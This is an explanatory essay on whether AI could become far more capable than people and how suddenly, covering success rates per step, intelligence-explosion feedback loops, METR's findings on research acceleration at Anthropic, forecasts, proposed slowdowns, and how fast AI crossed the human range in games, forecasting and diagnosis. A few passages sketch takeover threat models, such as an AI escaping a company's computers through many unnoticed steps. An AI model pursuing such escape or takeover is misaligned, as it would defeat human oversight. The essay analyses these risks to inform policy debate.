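An AI whose success rate per step rises from 70% to 95% goes from almost always failing a ten-step task to usually completing it, but it still almost always fails a hundred-step task. If the rate rises another four points, to 99%, the AI makes a fifth as many mistakes and can suddenly complete the hundred-step task more than a third of the time.

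Being able to fix mistakes also raises an AI's chance of success. If an AI that is 70% reliable on each step can notice a failed step and retry it once, its reliability per step rises to 91%, and its chance of completing ten steps rises from 3% to 39%. Some mistakes can't be undone, though, such as a burglar setting off an alarm.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) described tasks, such as arithmetic with several digits, on which small models did no better than guessing and larger ones suddenly did well. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the suddenness often came from the scoring, which counted a sum as right only if every digit was right. When the researchers gave partial credit, many of the jumps became steady improvements. This explains the graphs well, but the jump is still real for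 someone who needs the whole sum to be correct.

### Smooth scores and real power

Scott Alexander made a similar argument about Mythos Preview's hacking, in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes. If an AI starts at an IQ of 100 and gains a point a year, its score on tasks that require an IQ of 120 will jump from 0% to 100% in year 20. Alexander thought Mythos Preview mostly continued steady progress, since scores on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, had climbed from 17% to 100% over eighteen months. Mowshowitz accepted that anyone can make a smooth trend look abrupt by choosing a threshold, but replied that some thresholds also exist outside the test, such as whether an AI can break into a particular network.

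A smooth rise in a capability index does not rule out a sudden gain in power. For instance, an AI trying to escape from a company's computers might have to complete dozens of steps, each without being noticed. How suddenly such a plan became feasible would depend on how many mistakes the AI could recover from and how much the defenders had improved.

A steep rise in test scores doesn't necessarily mean a gain in power either. In 1858, the first transatlantic telegraph cable sent short messages at a speed over 2,000 years ahead of the trend. But it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was still faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. Similarly, Lee points out that AI benchmarks mostly consist of self-contained tasks with clear goals and easily checked answers. In a real workplace, people may have to work out what needs doing, depend on colleagues, and change their aims halfway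 through. A model that solves nearly every problem in FrontierMath may still be bad at running a project.

Revenue is a rough measure of how useful AI is outside such tests, and its growth also seemed to be speeding up in early 2026. Todd estimated that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at a rate of 8 times a year in the first months of 2026. But much of this acceleration came from Anthropic, which had been growing about ten times a year, becoming a larger share of the total, while OpenAI had been growing three to four times a year. If one company starts with revenue of 90 and grows 3.5 times a year, and another starts with 10 and grows tenfold each year, their total grows 4.2 times in the first year, 5.1 times in the second and 6.6 times in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed.

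The indices are most useful as a warning that some new ability will soon be possible, without showing which one. Mowshowitz says that he and others expected AI to reach Mythos Preview's level of hacking fairly soon, but that the timing seems to have surprised even Anthropic. A forecaster of long-range missiles could use physics to calculate the speed a rocket needed to cross the ocean, then watch rockets approach that speed. Nobody can yet calculate what ECI score would enable an AI to take over a company's computers, let alone a country.

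## Must AI become far more capable than people, and could it happen suddenly?

AI will eventually reach that score, whatever it is, if its capability keeps rising and nobody stops it. This is inevitable, as some people claim, only if nature allows minds far more capable than ours and people keep building AI until they make one. Nature very probably does allow such minds. People can choose whether to keep building, though companies with rivals rarely feel that they have a choice.

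### Why AI is unlikely to stop at human level

The human brain evolved to run on about 20 watts and fit through a birth canal, but engineers building AI don't face those limits. Bostrom noted in *Superintelligence* that a neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor ran at about two billion cycles a second. The comparison exaggerates the difference in speed, because a language model needs billions of operations to produce one word. Even so, today's models write faster than most people can read. Developers can also make a model larger or let it work on a problem for longer, whereas nobody can enlarge a person's brain.

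Copying probably matters more than speed. It takes more than twenty years to raise and educate one researcher, but a company can run as many copies of a trained AI as its computers can hold. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimated how large a workforce such copying could produce. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, as well as staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

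OpenAI alone has enough computers to generate about ten trillion tokens, or fragments of words, a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models generated about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, a human working day. At that rate, ten trillion tokens a day would be enough for 20 million AI researchers, though the real figure could be ten times higher or lower. The estimate also assumes that an expert-level AI would need no more computing power than today's models. If it needed a hundred times more, the workforce would shrink to 200,000, still far more than the thousands of researchers at the leading companies.

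There is also no sign that ability stops at the level of the best people. Chess programs overtook the world champion and kept improving. Naam, in an essay for the economist Noah Smith's blog, expects the same wherever a machine can generate unlimited practice problems and check its own answers. He thinks this is already happening in parts of mathematics, and mentions an OpenAI model's resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

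Superintelligence requires more than this, because it means outperforming the best people at nearly all mental tasks. Naam points out that even the strongest models need far more training data than a person does, struggle to learn reliably from experience, and fail at things people find easy. Nobody has shown that any of these weaknesses is permanent.

### Where extra ability makes little difference

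Even a superintelligence could only draw at noughts and crosses against a person who plays perfectly. Most real work leaves more room for improvement, but the amount varies. Suppose the best doctors get 85% of diagnoses right, and in 10% of cases the available tests can't settle the answer. Then neither doctors nor an AI could reliably get more than 90% right without a new test.

Slow experiments also limit how quickly AI could advance technology. A drug that takes two years to design and eight years to test would still take eight years to test if an AI designed it in an afternoon. Chan and colleagues accept that even AI systems that outperform people at everything might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. An AI might need fewer experiments than people do, but researchers would still have to wait for patients to fall ill or recover.

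Training data can also run short. The supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress beyond 2028. Developers have partly replaced internet text by letting models attempt problems and learn from the attempts that succeed. This works well for mathematics and programming but may work much less well for biology, where checking whether an attempt succeeded can take months.

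These limits would make AI's advantage uneven, but they are no reason to expect AI to stay near human level overall. They also offer only limited protection against a takeover, because breaking into computers is digital work with quick feedback and plenty of room for improvement. But building factories and weapons is slower, so an AI with a large advantage in software might still need people for years.

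Smith, who introduced Naam's essay, has no firm view on whether there will be an intelligence explosion, but he expects the AI of 2040 to look "godlike" either way. Simple extrapolation lends this some support. If the top score on Epoch AI's capabilities index kept rising by 14 points a year, its average pace since GPT-4, it would gain about 180 points by 2040, three and a half times the whole rise from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5.2. Trends in computing often break within a few years, so this is a weak forecast, but it shows how little the claim that AI will far surpass people depends on a sudden jump.

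### How the feedback loop works

The speed of an intelligence explosion depends on how much harder each improvement is than the last. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) deliberately includes feedback loops that only multiply the speed of progress and loops whose gains soon taper off.

Researchers describe the balance with a number called *r*, which is how many times software efficiency doubles each time the total research done on it by people and AIs doubles. Software efficiency is how much AI a fixed set of chips can run or train.

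If *r* is 2, one doubling of efficiency takes only half a doubling of total research, so the total has to grow by a factor of 1.41. Each doubling of efficiency then needs 1.41 times as much new research as the one before. But if AI does all the research, software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. They finish in 1.41 ÷ 2, or 0.71, of the time. If *r* is 0.5, each doubling needs four times as much research as the last, and a workforce twice as large takes twice as long to do it. If nothing else limits the research, the general rule is:

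time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last one = 2^(1/r − 1)

If the first doubling takes a year, the next three take about 8, 6 and 4 months when *r* is 2, and 2, 4 and 8 years when *r* is 0.5. When *r* is exactly 1, the extra workers cancel out the extra difficulty, and progress continues at a steady rate.

The best available estimates of *r* for AI research come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose work Chan and colleagues use. They compared progress in three areas of AI research with the number of people publishing in each, and got central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. The uncertainty is large, and in two of the three areas the 90% range extends below 1, where progress would slow down. The estimates may be too high, because computing power was growing quickly in the same years and may have produced some of the gains that the method attributes to researchers. But they also mostly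 leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training, which could make them too low.

Chan and colleagues calculated what these estimates would mean if AI took over all AI research. The software used to train AI now doubles in efficiency about every four and a half months. On the average estimate, each doubling would take 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today.

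The 17 months depend not only on *r* but also on how much a larger workforce speeds up research at any given moment. The value that Chan and colleagues use implies that doubling the workforce makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to reconcile with their warning that extra researchers duplicate one another's work. If doubling the workforce only doubled the pace, the same *r* would give 23 months. If it raised the pace by 41%, the answer would be 44 months. But the calculation is conservative in one respect, because it starts at today's pace, which assumes that replacing thousands of human researchers with millions of AIs would make no difference at first.

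The equation predicts infinite progress in the nineteenth month, which is impossible. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this and expect *r* to fall below 1 as AI approaches physical limits. Nobody knows how far away those limits are. The equation can therefore show whether progress would start to accelerate, but not how capable AI would be when the acceleration stopped.

### Would the loop produce a jump?

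Nine doublings would take nearly three and a half years at today's pace. Fitting them into 17 months would be extraordinary, but it would not be a ten-year discontinuity, and companies would probably release several models along the way.

The size of the steps depends on how often new models appear. At ten times today's pace, a company that finished a model every three months would gain two and a half years of progress each time, which is a jump of two and a quarter years after subtracting the three months that passed. To make a ten-year jump between one model and the next, the company would have to progress 41 times as fast as today. The loop could conceivably reach that speed, but it would pass through all the lower speeds first. People outside the company might not see those earlier stages, since AI developers use new systems internally before releasing them.

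Long training runs could slow the cycle in which AI models help design their successors, and make each step in capability larger. Chan and colleagues note that a training run can take three months or more, and a company can't use a model to design its successor until the model exists. The company can keep improving a finished model while the next one trains, and more efficient training would shorten the runs. No one knows how much time either method would save.

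### What limits on computing power change

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, and better software doesn't create more chips. In a simple case where labour and computing power contribute equally to research, doubling labour alone raises output by only 41%, and the exponent in the rule changes from 1/r − 1 to 1/r − 0.5.

| r | Time for each doubling compared with the last, no compute limit | The same, if computing power is fixed and half of what counts |
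|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| 1.4 | 0.82 | 1.16 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.89 |

With *r* at 1.4, close to the average of Ho and Whitfill's estimates, progress speeds up if chips don't matter and slows down if they account for half. Half is an invented figure, and nobody has measured the real share well. Companies also keep buying chips, so total progress could accelerate even if software alone wouldn't be enough.

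The few data that exist on this question support different conclusions, depending on how large useful experiments have to be. Chan and colleagues report that an explosion driven by software alone looks impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient software wouldn't remove this limit, because it would make both the experiments and the training runs larger. If small experiments are enough to predict what will work at full size, the limit is much weaker. Developers already make some predictions of this kind, and AIs might learn to make better ones.

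### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct evidence on whether the loop has started. METR concluded that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3.

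Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR made this estimate. METR staff, equivalent to two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the test scores.

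METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If the pace has risen to 1.9 times the old rate, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, and progress without AI would be about 1.2 times the old rate.

In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model gave a much higher figure, saying it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae reports that METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little thought. But even if they were right, the company as a whole could have sped up far less. If AI does 45% of the work 12 times as fast and people do the rest at the old speed, all the work together goes 1.7 times as fast. Making AI's share infinitely fast would raise that only to 1.8 times.

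This is how a few tasks that AI can't do could hold back the loop, and how the loop could later accelerate abruptly. If AI's share of the work rose from 45% to 90%, the same twelvefold gain would make the whole loop nearly six times as fast.

Others can't easily check METR's conclusions, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

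The acceleration surprised some of the people who had thought about it most. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

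The loop can sustain itself only if AI can keep accelerating progress without any growth in human staff or computing power. AI companies are still adding both, so a doubled pace does not show that it can. METR found that people at Anthropic mainly use AI as an assistant, although there were signs that AIs working alone would soon contribute more. It saw nothing in algorithms, chips or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind several times about the possible obstacles and has no confidence in that conclusion.

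### Can AI do the research itself?

Research taste is one skill that people still contribute. It includes choosing problems, designing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested models on the experimental part, using eight new problems resembling real AI research. Each model chose which experiments to run and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent did the programming for every model, so a model couldn't do better by writing better code. Each attempt ended after 40 hours of computing on an H100, a powerful AI chip, or 120 hours of real time.

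Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and compared the models with the best human attempt on each. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost. The 95% range for that efficiency ratio is 1.15 to 4.37, so the model's lead could be small.

The trend is harder to interpret. Measured by efficiency, the models have doubled their ability about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But measured by their final scores, they have doubled it every 14.6 months throughout, with no acceleration. This may be because researchers of any kind make most of their progress early and then work for many hours to gain the last few points, so a model that scores only slightly higher can reach the human score many hours sooner. If so,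 the three-month doubling reflects how progress slows on these problems more than a sudden improvement in taste.

Sherburn also gave the models their problems and at most five days on each, so the results don't show whether the models can choose good problems or complete a long project.

Naam bases much of his scepticism on OpenAI's records of how its models perform in the company's own research. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without human help 86% of the time. Over the first seven months of 2026, the longest tasks on which they succeeded 80% of the time were about 15 minutes long. On METR's programming tests, Mythos Preview had the same success rate on tasks of about three hours, 12 times as long.

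A twelvefold gap would delay automation by only about 15 months if ability on real research doubled every 129 days, as ability on tests does. Naam's better evidence is that July's results were similar to the average for the whole seven months, which suggests slow growth. But OpenAI's staff may have given the models harder tasks as the models improved.

Anthropic's figures look more favourable to AI. Chan and colleagues report that AI did 1% of the company's research and development by itself in March 2026 and 26% by August, with people supervising only in broad terms. Naam cites another of the company's charts, which shows AI collaborating on or leading more than 90% of research tasks but completing none autonomously. Both sets of figures can be true, since a person who checks in occasionally may still catch the important mistakes.

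### How strong is the loop now?

Naam estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. Suppose a loop sustains itself when each improvement leads to another of equal size. In a loop five times weaker, each improvement would lead to another one-fifth its size, and together they would add up to 1.25 times the first. In a loop ten times weaker, the total would be about 1.11 times the first.

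Chan and colleagues agree with Naam that AI's contribution has not yet reached the necessary threshold, but they think newer systems are probably approaching it. Naam's figure is less reassuring if the loop is getting stronger quickly. Growing by a factor of 5 to 10 would take two to three and a half years if the loop's strength doubled every year, but only 7 to 10 months if it doubled every three months, like the efficiency of models on TasteVal. Nobody has measured the rate directly. Naam also says that he could be wrong, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and that the field needs better data.

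*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that researchers disagree about whether an intelligence explosion is possible, when it might happen and how dangerous it would be.

### When forecasters expect an explosion

METR's report immediately led forecasters at the AI Futures Project to predict faster progress. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, they say they now expect an AI that can take over AI research to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development much. Before the report, Lifland's median date was about 2030. The forecasters calculate that, if METR is right, AI's acceleration of research is five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*.

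Part of the apparent disagreement between forecasters arises because they are answering different questions.

| Forecaster | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | When could AI take over AI research? | Probably in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | Will AI be able to do all white-collar work before 2028? | 35% to 65% likely, depending on the forecaster |
| Mowshowitz | Will AI be able to take over AI research in 2027? | Somewhat less than 50% likely |
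| Erdil | Will an explosion produce AI better than any human expert before 2029? | About 20% likely |
| MacAskill | How fast would progress be once AI does the research? | Three to five years of progress in one |
| Chan and colleagues | How fast could progress become after full automation? | Ten times today's pace within about 18 months, if *r* holds and nothing else limits it |
| Naam | Is the present loop strong enough to run away? | No, it is 5 to 10 times too weak even to sustain itself |

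Someone could accept the AI Futures Project's date for automation and still agree with MacAskill that progress would then become only a few times faster. Erdil's forecast is harder to reconcile with the Project's, since his median date for full automation is 2040.

The short forecasts rest heavily on one company's recent results. Mowshowitz expects very rapid progress, but thinks some people are overreacting and treating superintelligence in 2027 as the standard case. He points out that a small change in the rate of acceleration can greatly change the predicted date, as it does in the calculation by Chan and colleagues. Erdil gives roughly a one-in-five chance within about two years, which would still be a good reason to prepare.

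### People could stop

The AI Futures Project states its assumption that nobody will deliberately slow AI down much, and the word "inevitably" relies on the same assumption without stating it. People have declined to develop possible technologies before. After scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, many countries banned human cloning, and there is still no confirmed human clone. Airlines offered faster-than-sound flights from 1976 to 2003, but none does today. Neither case involved anything like the money and military power that AI could bring, so they show that stopping is possible, but not that it is likely.

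KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on 12 September 2026 urging the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety measures could catch up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, disagreed. At the time, METR staff inside Anthropic were finding that its models were improving about twice as fast as before. A company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals, so his appeal needs some way to make all companies slow down together.

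Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider limiting how much capabilities may increase in a given period, or making further development conditional on adequate safety measures. They also want procedures for pausing particular work in data centres, and tools for checking whether companies and countries are keeping to an agreement. The AI Futures Project goes further, proposing an industry-wide pause followed by an international treaty. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress in September 2026, but it has not become law. The magazine *Reason* reported in November that the bill would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development.

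A limit on the pace of AI progress would mainly address the suddenness claim. If regulators held AI to 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, it could still gain 180 points by 2040, but people would have years to examine the systems as they improved. A ban on superintelligence would address the superiority claim directly, if lawmakers could define the term well enough to say which systems are illegal. Either kind of rule would delay medical and other benefits, and Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use a badly written one to slow every company except its favourite.

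Checking compliance would be difficult because much of the evidence exists only inside the companies. Inspectors can find large data centres, but an inspector who only counted chips would probably have missed Anthropic's acceleration, since METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Anthropic has committed to admitting outside evaluators as part of its plans for pacing development, which would help if they could see unreleased models and how staff use them. Limiting chips might still slow development even where counting them fails to reveal an acceleration. If useful experiments need a great deal of computing power, a chip shortage would slow AI systems doing research as well as human researchers. If useful experiments need little, the feedback loop of AI speeding up AI research would be stronger, and chip limits would restrain it less.

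## How large are the differences in ability among people, and how fast does AI pass through them?

Slowing AI progress would give people more time with systems of roughly human ability, but how much more depends on the gap in ability between the least and most capable people. AI may cross a small gap almost at once, even at a modest pace, but if the gap is large, AI will be better than some people and worse than others for years.

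Yudkowsky drew the first picture in his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*. His line of intelligence runs from a mouse to a chimpanzee, then to the village idiot and Einstein almost side by side, and continues far beyond them. People usually imagine the village idiot and Einstein at opposite ends. Yudkowsky reasoned that the two men's brains have the same parts and differ by minor genetic adjustments at most. When he showed the drawing at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter told him that Einstein belonged far to the right.

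The essay compares brain designs and makes no forecast about speed. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* describes how some people go further and reason that if human brains are nearly identical, getting from a mediocre mind to a brilliant one should take little engineering, so AI progress around human level will seem very fast.

### Similar brains, different results

Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, rejected that step with an analogy. In a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, some go hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl. A crawling car may just have a broken fuel tank, which a mechanic could fix in an afternoon because somebody has already designed a fast car. An inventor whose first home-made car reaches two miles an hour has no such design, and may be two centuries away from a rocket car. Similarly, the cleverest people may have the same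 brain design as everyone else, in better working order. Grace's most extreme example is that a dead person's brain closely resembles a living one, yet computers did not quickly surpass living people after matching the abilities of dead ones long ago.

A commenter objected that dead brains lack electrical activity, which is what matters. Grace replied that this was her point, since brains can look alike and still differ in important ways. The commenter also asked whether an AI might have a good design but work poorly because of a small flaw, so that fixing the flaw would make it much better. Grace thought this unlikely, because developers working hard on a good design would already have made the easy fixes. That is usually true, but language models may have been a partial exception in 2024, when the first reasoning models improved considerably on ordinary ones.

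Grace also explained the differences among people in evolutionary terms. Every generation acquires new harmful mutations, and natural selection gradually removes them. If many of these mutations affect the brain, people will differ in intelligence by an amount that depends on how often mutations appear, how much harm they do and how strongly selection acts against them. These differences would exist whether a better brain was easy or hard to design, so we can learn little from them about how quickly engineers could improve an AI.

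In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex, 2017), Scott Alexander considered another explanation, that people may differ greatly only at tasks that brains did not evolve for, such as multiplying ten-digit numbers, which a few prodigies find easy. Driving seemed to be a counterexample. It relies on recognising objects and coordinating movements, which brains evolved to do, yet self-driving cars in 2017 seemed to have stalled between the worst human drivers and the best. Driverless taxis have since entered regular service in several cities, but this took years.

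Grace's argument removes a reason to expect AI to pass through the range of human ability quickly, but gives no reason to expect it to do so slowly. AI Impacts accepts this, and says the differences in ability among people support few conclusions about the pace of AI progress.

### What a rating measures

Chess has one of the best measures of human differences. In the Elo system, the gap between two players' ratings predicts the stronger player's average score, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as a half:

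expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−gap ÷ 400))

A 400-point rating lead gives an expected score of 0.91, and an 800-point lead gives 0.99. The table uses ratings from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020).

| Player | Rating | Expected score against the player in the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 800 | – |
| Average player | 1,500 | 0.98 |
| Professional | 2,200 | 0.98 |
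| Magnus Carlsen, highest human rating | 2,882 | 0.98 |
| Best program in July 2020 | 3,558 | 0.98 |

Each player would beat the one before heavily, and by about the same margin. A beginner could expect about one point from 160,000 games against Carlsen. By this measure, the human range is three times as wide as the gap between Carlsen and the best program of 2020. The last row is only a rough comparison, because programs earn their ratings mostly against other programs.

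But the size of these rating gaps depends on the game as well as the players. If a coin toss decided half of all chess games, a player with an 800-point lead would score about 0.75 per game instead of 0.99, and the rating formula would put the lead at less than 200 points, even though the players' skill was the same. Chess rating gaps therefore don't carry over to business or politics, where luck matters more and there is no agreed way to measure performance.

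IQ covers more kinds of thinking, but it ranks people against one another. About one person in 740 scores 145 or higher, but a score of 145 doesn't mean that someone is 45% more intelligent than average. Because the scale is built from human results, it can't score a mouse or a superintelligence, so it can't show how much of Yudkowsky's line people occupy.

AI Impacts collected other evidence that people vary widely. In a 1957 study of research laboratories, the physicist William Shockley found that the top scientists were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive ones. In one year's Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics contest for undergraduates, a third of entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. But small differences in ability can produce large differences in results. If research has eight steps whose effects multiply, someone who is a third better at each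 step will produce ten times as much. So people's brains could be almost as similar as Yudkowsky thought even if their achievements differ as much as Hofstadter thought.

### Is there a ladder at all?

The writer Kevin Kelly rejects both pictures. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium, he argues that intelligence is a mixture of many abilities, so minds can't be placed on a single scale from mice up to geniuses. Nobody can correctly rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which no person could do, and a pocket calculator is better than any person at arithmetic. Kelly concludes that the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless. He also expects that, because of trade-offs, specialised minds will always outperform one that can do everything.

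*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophical critique of the same ladder, adds that plotting an exponential rise in intelligence requires being able to rank levels of intelligence.

Ranking intelligence on a single line is less misleading for people than for AI. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so an overall ranking is somewhat informative. AI skills are much more uneven, so an average is much less informative. However, Kelly's objection doesn't make superintelligence impossible. An AI that beat the best people at nearly every mental task would be superior even without combining the tasks into one score, just as a decathlete who wins all ten events wins under any scoring system. Whether one AI could do this depends on the trade-offs Kelly described, and evidence on those has accumulated since he wrote.

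### How long the crossings took

No overall scale exists, so the best evidence on speed comes from individual tasks. AI Impacts identified when programs first matched weak human performance and when they surpassed the best human performance.

| Task | Start | End | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957, beginner | 2006, above the highest human rating | 49 years |
| Checkers (draughts) | 1952, respectable amateur | 1994, beat the second-highest-rated player ever | About 40 years |
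| Go | Before 1987, beginner | 2017, beat the top-ranked player | More than 30 years |
| StarCraft, a video game | Beginner | High professional | About 20 years |
| Image recognition | 2012, untrained person | 2015, trained person | 3 years |

The chess figure ends nine years after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, because winning one match did not prove that the computer was stronger overall. The starting rating is less certain because it comes from a book that gives no source. If it is right, programs gained about 43 points a year until they passed the best human, and about 47 a year over the next 14 years. Their progress neither paused nor jumped when they reached human level.

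Progress in Go was less even. Grace (2020) warns in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* that the early data are poor because programs rarely played in tournaments. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, from Slate Star Codex, describes fairly gradual improvement until a big leap with AlphaGo, a program made by Google's DeepMind. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player. By October a new version could win 89 out of 100 games against May's version, a gap of about 360 points by the Elo formula.

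The October version learned only by playing against itself for about 40 days, starting from random moves. So a single system went from below the worst human player to above the best in weeks, whereas Go programs as a group had taken decades. Outsiders saw only a modest change, because an earlier program was already the best player. But if a company trained an AI this way on a wider range of skills, and no earlier system was close behind, the first version outsiders saw could already be far more capable than they were.

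Image recognition was the quickest crossing in the table, partly because of where AI Impacts set the start and end points. The test allows five guesses at what a picture shows and counts the answer as right if any guess is correct. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) sets the "untrained" level at the median of five people, who got between 74% and 89% right. The "trained" level is the score of the better of two people who had studied the categories, who got 94.9% right. Nobody knows how well a gifted person would do after years of practice, as chess masters have had. The best program of 2010 got almost 72% right, just below the weakest of the five, so starting from that person's level would probably lengthen the crossing to four or five years.

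The crossings that began later were shorter, which suggests that AI now moves through the human range faster. The comparison is shaky because the tasks differ, and so do the chosen start and end levels. For example, AI Impacts measured StarCraft only up to high professional level. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a later project, tried to date more crossings but turned mainly to other questions. One reason was that researchers had tested some programs only against experts, so nobody recorded when those programs passed a beginner.

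### Forecasting

Predicting world events is closer to ordinary judgement than playing a board game is. The forecasting site Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the professionals' lead in each season measured.

| Season | Professionals' lead, points per question |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | 11.3 |
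| October–December 2024 | 8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | 17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | 20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

By the middle of 2025, the professionals' lead over the bots had more than doubled in six months, and there was no sign in these results that the bots were about to catch up. By the next measurement the lead had almost disappeared, and the summer's lead of 0.26 points is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

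This looks more like a jump than anything in chess, but there are no results between June 2025 and spring 2026, so the bots could have improved steadily during those months. The questions also change every season, which makes the scores noisy. The earlier results do not form a clear trend, so AI Impacts' method could not be used to estimate how many years early the improvement came.

ForecastBench, a forecasting test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, suggests a similar pace. It compares AI with members of the public and with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. It uses a form of the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability someone gave and what happened (1 if the event occurred and 0 if not), so lower is better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that by October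 2025 AI models were ahead of the typical member of the public, but that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081. By July 2026, the institute judged that the gap had probably closed (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*).

In forecasting, AI has crossed a nontrivial range of human ability. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead. In September 2026, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, which no AI had won before.

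However, AI may not be level with the best human forecasters. Four of Metaculus's ten professionals beat every individual bot in the summer, and a team of all 274 bots scored 12 points per question lower than the professionals. On ForecastBench, some questions come with the current price from a prediction market, where people bet on the answer. *The copier line* found that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than the price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. People and AIs can look equally good on such questions by staying close to the same price.

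There may also be little room to improve on the best people. Sports leagues, for instance, try to keep teams evenly matched, so even a perfect forecaster would often be wrong about who wins. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* gives AI about a 70% chance of far surpassing top human forecasters and a 30% chance of levelling off near them. If it levels off, the cause may be the unpredictability of the world rather than a weakness in AI.

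### Diagnosis

In October 2026 the journal *Science* published a test of Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO. The system started with a simulated patient's first complaint, then chose which questions to ask and which tests to order. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, it correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 difficult published cases, while generalist physicians with reference materials got 36%. On 325 cases from emergency departments, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

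The physicians in the study do not represent the top of the human range. UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* points out that specialists or whole medical teams usually handle such difficult cases, and that the study did not test them. The result shows that AI is well ahead of a generalist working alone, but not whether it has passed the best doctors. It also can't show how long AI took to overtake generalists, because it compares people and AI at a single time. The study also used simulated patients, who are never frightened, confused or unwilling to talk.

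The study is also evidence against Kelly's claim about trade-offs. GPT-5, a general-purpose model, got 79% right by itself with a short prompt, and Microsoft's specialised software added only about four percentage points. The leading forecasting bots also run on general-purpose language models, though the best of them use extra data and techniques. Some trade-offs remain, since specialised programs still play much better chess than language models do, but a general model can now outperform many professionals in fields that have little in common.

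### A separate range for every skill

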